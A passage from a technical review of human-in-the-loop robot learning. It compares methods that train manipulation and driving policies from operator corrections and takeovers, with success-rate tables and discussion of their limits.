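| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% / 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% / 10.7% |

Both methods learned to pick up the bottle, but only Q-OIL learned to stretch the pocket and insert it. The gap of fifteen successes to none is too large to be chance in the 30 test episodes. It could still be luck in training, because each method seems to have been trained only once per task. The coffee result, seven successes to three, could be chance in the test episodes.

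### Deciding where to stay close to the person

Q-OIL gives every correction step the same bonus. Zhao and colleagues instead vary the influence of corrections from state to state. Their method, SiLRI, fits a model of what operators do in each state, with an average action a_h(s) and a spread σ(s). The policy minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − a_h(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1).

The weight λ(s) on imitation grows when the policy's distance from the average human action exceeds the limit set by the spread, and shrinks towards zero when the distance is within that limit. Imitation has three times the weight of the critic at λ = 3 and none at λ = 0, where only the critic counts.

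In hanging up a decorative knot, SiLRI reached a steady 100% success rate after an hour of training. HG-DAgger improved faster at first but fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its data. On another task, a version of SiLRI with a fixed imitation weight also improved quickly at first and later got worse.

SiLRI treats consistency as a sign of quality. If every operator makes the same mistake in a state, their actions vary little and the method keeps the policy close to the mistake. It would also constrain the policy less where operators use two equally good approaches.

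ReF-HIL selects corrections by the task's outcome. It trains a reference policy and its values on demonstrations and on corrections that the operator carried through to success. In states from this data, if the main critic's estimate for the reference action is below the reference value, training raises the estimate. The method also ranks up to ten robot actions before each takeover below the reference action. Brief corrections that hand control back to the robot don't train the reference policy, but they help define a "fence" around actions that people have taken. Inside the fence, the policy follows the critic freely. Outside it, training pulls the policy back towards the reference action.

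On a two-stage cable-routing task, ReF-HIL reached 90% success after about 62 minutes. At about 70 minutes, it was at 90%, while a version with an imitation penalty inside the fence was at 45%, with one training run for each. The fence doesn't always help. Without it, success at assembling gears rose from 95% to 100%, and the robot took about half as long. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that the fence can hold a policy back when corrections are inconsistent.

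### When copying corrections works better

Luo, Wang and colleagues also trained three earlier methods on the same robot, with the same 20 demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates over 60 test episodes.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
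| Assembling gears | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL and SiLRI on every task, although the developers of those two methods reported the opposite. Other groups also had trouble with HIL-SERL. It never hung up the knot in Zhao and colleagues' tests. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had people supervise simulated robots, it failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps they allowed.

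Practice time probably explains much of this. ReF-HIL reached 90% in 18 to 63 minutes, while HIL-SERL's own experiments often ran for longer. Zhao and colleagues point to their larger workspace. They moved objects up to 30 centimetres in each direction and didn't restrict rotation, while earlier work moved them less than 10 centimetres, so their robots had far more to explore. Each group also tested a rival to its own method, and researchers rarely tune a rival's settings as much as their own. Still, when practice is short, copying imperfect corrections can work better than grading them with a critic that hasn't learned enough.

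The critic's errors are largest early in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues compared two critics' estimates with the recorded outcome of one successful cable-routing run. After about five minutes of training, the critic without a human reference was off by 0.648 on average and badly undervalued the early steps, so it could reject a good correction made far from the goal. The critic with the reference was off by 0.136 on average, although it overestimated parts of the run.

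### The cost of knowing whether the task succeeded

All of these methods need a way to detect success, and that detection can also be wrong. HIL-SERL's classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate after training on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. Zhao and colleagues warn that a classifier with 95% precision before the robot begins training can still make many errors once the robot starts exploring. If a classifier wrongly detected success in 1% of frames, and the errors were independent, a failed run of 200 frames would have an 87% chance of being rewarded. Real errors tend to cluster, so they affect fewer runs, but they are easier to exploit because the policy can learn to return to the position that triggers them. Zhao and colleagues' operators used a foot pedal to correct wrong labels during training, and the classifier retrained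 on the corrected labels.

Grading corrections by outcome still takes a lot of human work. In ReF-HIL, operators mark states from which the robot can't recover, so that the critic doesn't overvalue those states. RECAP relies on people to judge episodes and reset the scene, and each round of box assembly took 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. Collecting this many attempts is practical on a tabletop, where a failure usually wastes a minute and may bend a box.

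### What driving research uses instead

On a public road, the supervisor's job is to prevent the bad outcomes that the critic would need to learn from. Suppose one in 500 of a car's mistakes would cause a crash if nobody intervened. Then 10,000 mistakes would cause 20 crashes, but if drivers correct every mistake, the log contains 10,000 safe arrivals. A critic trained on arrivals would score necessary and pointless corrections almost the same. Nobody can recreate the same traffic afterward to test what would have happened without the correction.

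One substitute is a simulator, where crashes do no real harm. DRARL and TakeVLA train the policy in reconstructed scenes. The outcomes are only as realistic as the simulated road users. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out, the critic will learn that pulling out is safe.

Another approach is to combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu et al., 2023) does for difficult driving scenarios. This requires someone to write a reward for good driving, and a reward that covers only collisions and progress does not penalise a manoeuvre for frightening the passengers.

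Another option, used in RLIF and LfDI, is to treat the supervisor's reaction as the outcome. RECAP and ROVE could in principle do the same with a fleet's stored data, since both retrain between batches rather than while the policy is driving. The critic could learn to predict the distance to the next takeover instead of the number of steps to success. But it would then misjudge discretionary takeovers and tolerated mistakes, as RLIF does, because the people whose corrections it grades would also supply its measure of success.

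## Collecting cleaner corrections

The training methods covered so far use takeover logs as recorded. Developers can also change the controls, the display or the procedure so that people step in earlier, take over more smoothly or explain what they were correcting.

### Showing the operator the robot's plan

PHIL, the method in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, lets the operator step in before a mistake happens. The operator wears a headset that draws the planned path of each of the two gripper tips as a line in the real workspace. The gap between the lines shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. The policy plans 30 actions at 20 per second, so the preview covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half second.

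If the plan looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger and moves the arm with a hand controller. The policy keeps making plans, which the headset displays but the robot doesn't execute. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions that the robot performed starting at the same moment. The operator releases the trigger when the latest plan looks acceptable, and PHIL doesn't count that plan as rejected. A two-second takeover covers four plans, so it yields up to three pairs.

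For many current robot policies, the probability of an action is hard to compute, so PHIL's preference loss compares imitation losses instead. If ℓ(A) is the imitation loss for a chunk of actions A, A⁺ the executed chunk and A⁻ the rejected one, the total loss for a pair is

L = L_demonstrations − λ · ln σ(β · (ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺))).

The first term keeps the policy close to the original demonstrations, and λ sets the weight of the second.

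Tests of PHIL covered four real tasks, including folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. Each policy trained on five episodes of corrections. With a diffusion policy, PHIL averaged 70.3% success, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With X-VLA, a large pretrained policy, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. But HG-DAgger used corrections that the operator made without the headset, so the two methods differed in both how corrections were collected and the training loss.

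Another test separated the two. The table shows the average success rate over the four tasks, with 25 trials each, for the diffusion policy trained on the fewest demonstrations. That policy averaged 16% before any corrections.

| Correction episodes | Imitation (HG-DAgger) | PHIL's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five without the headset | 37% | 31% |
| Five with the headset | 40% | 54% |
| Three without and two with | 52% | 12% |

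Earlier corrections alone added three points, which could easily be chance, and the new loss alone lowered the result by six. Only the combination clearly helped, perhaps because late corrections often start with a retreat, and learning to prefer retreating does little to teach the task.

The results for mixed data are harder to explain. Training with PHIL's loss did worse than the uncorrected policy, while plain imitation did almost as well as PHIL at its best. An operator with a headset will still miss some mistakes, so real data would probably be mixed too. But each result comes from only five episodes, so bad luck could account for part of the drop.

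The evidence is clearer on unnecessary recoveries, such as backing away when nothing has gone wrong. In 120 successful episodes, policies that imitated corrections made without the headset produced 214 unnecessary recoveries, compared with 21 for policies that imitated corrections made with it. Both groups used the same loss and similar amounts of correction data, so the roughly tenfold difference must come mainly from how the operator made the corrections. Stepping in earlier made the robot's movements cleaner but barely changed how often imitation succeeded.

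A preview can also cause needless takeovers. The policy replans every half second, so an operator may interrupt a plan that the policy was about to drop.

### Taking over without a jolt

When the operator presses the trigger, PHIL's software matches the controller's current pose to the gripper's and from then on copies only the controller's movements. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) does the same for a robotic hand that an operator controls with a glove:

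command = q₀ + R(glove now) − R(glove at takeover),

where q₀ is the robot's joint angles at the takeover and R converts a glove reading into joint angles. Suppose a robot finger is bent by 60 degrees around a drill, and the operator's finger moves from 10 to 15 degrees. Direct copying would open the robot's finger to 15 degrees, but this formula bends it to 65. The operator switches control with a foot pedal, which also gives the log an exact record of who was in control.

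*Hand-in-the-Loop* found that this kind of subtraction reduced the jump in the hand's command by about 86% compared with direct copying on a task with a bread clip. The paper's proposed interface, which also keeps the thumb and fingertips properly opposed, reduced the jump by 99.8%. In ten trials of the small-parts task, the proposed interface needed one retry and subtraction needed nine, because fingers that drift out of line can't pinch well.

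The researchers then trained a policy on an extra hour of corrections from their interface. On three long tasks, it scored an average of 19% higher than a policy trained on an extra hour of ordinary demonstrations. They didn't train a policy on an extra hour of corrections with abrupt handovers, so the gain may come from using corrections in general rather than from the interface.

### Correcting without taking over

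An operator can also adjust the policy's movements without taking over. *Hand-in-the-Loop* has a mode that adds the operator's wrist movements to the policy's arm commands. Policies trained on data from this mode generally did better than those trained on data from full takeovers.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) puts a handle on the robot's arm and makes the arm behave like a spring around its planned path. The stiffness is about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a 10-newton push moves the arm about a centimetre off the path. The policy keeps running during corrections, and the person can feel where it is moving the arm. A button on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends, and a sensor measures the contact forces.

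A small second network learns these adjustments and adds them to the original policy's actions. The researchers trained it on 50 episodes of corrections for each of two tasks and tested it 20 times on each.

| Task | Original policy | Trained on takeovers | Trained on small adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing books up on a shelf | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| Fitting a belt onto two pulleys | 20% | 40% | 70% |

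The takeovers used the same handle and arm, so the hardware can't be the cause of the difference. Policies trained on the takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as pulling the fingers away from a book too early. The gap of six trials out of 20 on the belt task could be chance, but the gap on the book task is too large to be chance.

Cleaner data didn't help with every training method. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the original policy on corrections alone, the policy got worse no matter how they had collected the corrections.

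In this set-up, the network did best on the book task when training drew more often on data from just after the start of each correction. On XPENG's humanoid, by contrast, data from those first moments was unreliable. A person who already has a hand on the arm and can feel its motion probably has much less to adapt to when taking over.

The method works only for small errors, and the researchers recommend starting with a policy that already succeeds at least 10–20% of the time. The operator also has to stand within reach of the robot. The network learns to make no adjustment wherever the person made none, so it still learns to leave some missed mistakes uncorrected.

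### Robots that ask for help

Supervisors miss fewer mistakes if the robot can detect when it needs help. SafeDAgger, an early method, requests help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. This can make control switch back and forth many times. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of switches by an average of 60% on three simulated tasks by making each intervention last longer.

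Later that year, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, described a robot that asks for help in two cases. One is when the state is unfamiliar, which the robot judges from disagreement among several copies of its policy. The other is when a value function predicts that it will probably fail. The developer chooses how often the robot may ask, for example at 1% of time steps, and the method sets its thresholds accordingly. The cost to the supervisor is

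burden = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, L the time lost in switching control and I the number of human actions per intervention. In a simulated task with a ring and a peg, SafeDAgger averaged 3.9 interventions and 19.8 human actions per episode, compared with 0.9 and 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger costs the supervisor less once each switch takes more than about eight time steps.

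The ThriftyDAgger policy then succeeded in 73 of 100 trials without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. But it had received about twice as many human actions per episode, so better timing may explain only part of the gain. The case for having robots request help is stronger when one person supervises several of them. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots and completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger while playing a memory game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously and completed an average of 5.1.

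Supervisors may step in for reasons other than unfamiliarity or predicted failure, so Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tried to learn the supervisor's own criterion. Their method, AIM, starts with one or two runs in which the supervisor decides when to take over. When the supervisor's action differs from the policy's action in the same state by more than a threshold, AIM trains a value function to assign −1 to the supervisor's action and +1 to the policy's. A second rule spreads these values back to earlier states, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes the mistake. It asks when its next action scores higher than 95% of the actions in its past data.

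In a driving simulator, AIM reached 82% success, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. Each method had 2,000 steps of the supervisor's time. HG-DAgger's steps included time spent watching, so it collected only about 900 human actions, while AIM collected 1,900. A driver has to keep watching the road anyway, so AIM would lose much of this advantage over HG-DAgger in a real car. Its lead over ThriftyDAgger is more informative because both collected about the same amount of human data.

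Having the robot request takeovers keeps a supervisor from missing mistakes through inattention, provided that the robot detects them. But a robot that copies the supervisor's criterion for taking over also copies its flaws, such as tolerating a slight wobble or taking over before every motorway exit. AIM's experiments couldn't reveal this, because the supervisor was a trained network that took over whenever its action differed enough from the policy's, just as AIM assumes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the supervisor behaves correctly.

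Asking for help is also of little use if the help makes things worse. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much would follow an intervention. The training data included simulated operators of varying skill. In tests with real users, the robot made fewer unnecessary requests, and novices did better while experts did no worse. However, the method attributes all progress after an intervention to the operator, including any the robot would have made alone. The separate prediction of unaided progress only partly offsets this.

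### Recording the reason

An operator can also explain a correction after making it. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, ask for a short description, such as "keep the mug upright", and a correction type. A model that processes images and text turns these into a rule with a cost:

cost = gate × (correction term + λ · task term).

The gate is 1 when the rule applies, for instance while the robot is putting the mug down, and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the problem, such as how far the mug tilts, and the task term keeps the robot working towards its goal.

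The method then checks the rule against the log. The average score for the problem must be higher before the takeover than during the correction, and the rule must trigger at least once before the takeover. If a check fails, the model revises the rule. When the robot works alone, it generates several possible movements, predicts where the objects would go, and picks the movement with the lowest score. The policy doesn't change, so it doesn't learn to copy an awkward hand movement.

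On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with more corrections. The simulated robot used the simulator's own physics to predict the results of its movements, which no real robot can do.

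The rules also depend on well-judged takeovers. The threshold for triggering a rule is the lowest relevant score in the period before any takeover of that type. If the scores before three takeovers were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the threshold would be 0.2, so a single needless takeover could make the robot intervene in its own behaviour far too often. The checks assume that the person's correction reduced the problem. Bahety and colleagues note that the rules can't express contact forces, and that the robot can't recover if none of the movements it generates would work.

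### Cost, and what could work in a car

Supervising a real robot is slow, so *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has a person do the task with a handheld gripper while the policy makes predictions in the background. When the person's movement differs too much from those predictions, the person records a new demonstration from that point. On a table-clearing task, this took 73 milliseconds per recorded frame, compared with 413 for HG-DAgger on a robot, or about 15 minutes instead of 83 for 12,000 frames. The final policy also scored about five points higher, though each policy was tested in only ten trials.

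A policy could run in the background while a person drives the car normally. This avoids a handover that could spoil the data, but the person rarely reaches the states that the policy's own mistakes would lead to, which is the weakness DAgger was meant to fix.

A car could also display its planned path, as PPL did in a simulator. At 100 km/h, PHIL's 1.5-second preview would cover only 42 metres. Drivers in the manufacturers' real cars took 1.14 seconds on average to respond to a request, which would leave about a third of a second of the preview. A useful preview would have to reach further ahead, where the plan is more likely to change. A driver studying it on a screen also isn't watching the road.

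Aligning the controls matters less for steering than for the pedals, because in an ordinary car the steering wheel already turns with the front wheels. A driver who takes over with a foot off the accelerator may slow the car without meaning to, and the log will include the slowdown in the correction.

Small corrections that leave the system on look more promising. Tesla drivers can already press the accelerator without switching the system off, and a car could accept gentle steering in the same way. The developer would have to log the policy's command and the driver's input separately. A firm input would still have to give the driver full control, since a car that only partly responds to the driver could be dangerous in an emergency.

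A person still has to watch the road even if the car can request help, because the car may not detect its own mistake. Such requests work much better for a robot that can stop and wait than for a car in moving traffic.

The reason for a takeover is probably the easiest thing to collect. The Porsche commuters recorded voice notes, and Tesla's prompt accepts them too. The car could prompt the driver once the situation is calm, and could include LfDI's question about how late the takeover was. A developer could then compare the answer with the log, much as OopsieRecover does. If the driver says the car was drifting towards a lorry, the log should show the gap shrinking before the takeover and growing after it. This check would catch some careless answers, but it would miss a driver who took over out of habit and then blamed a lorry that was in fact getting closer.
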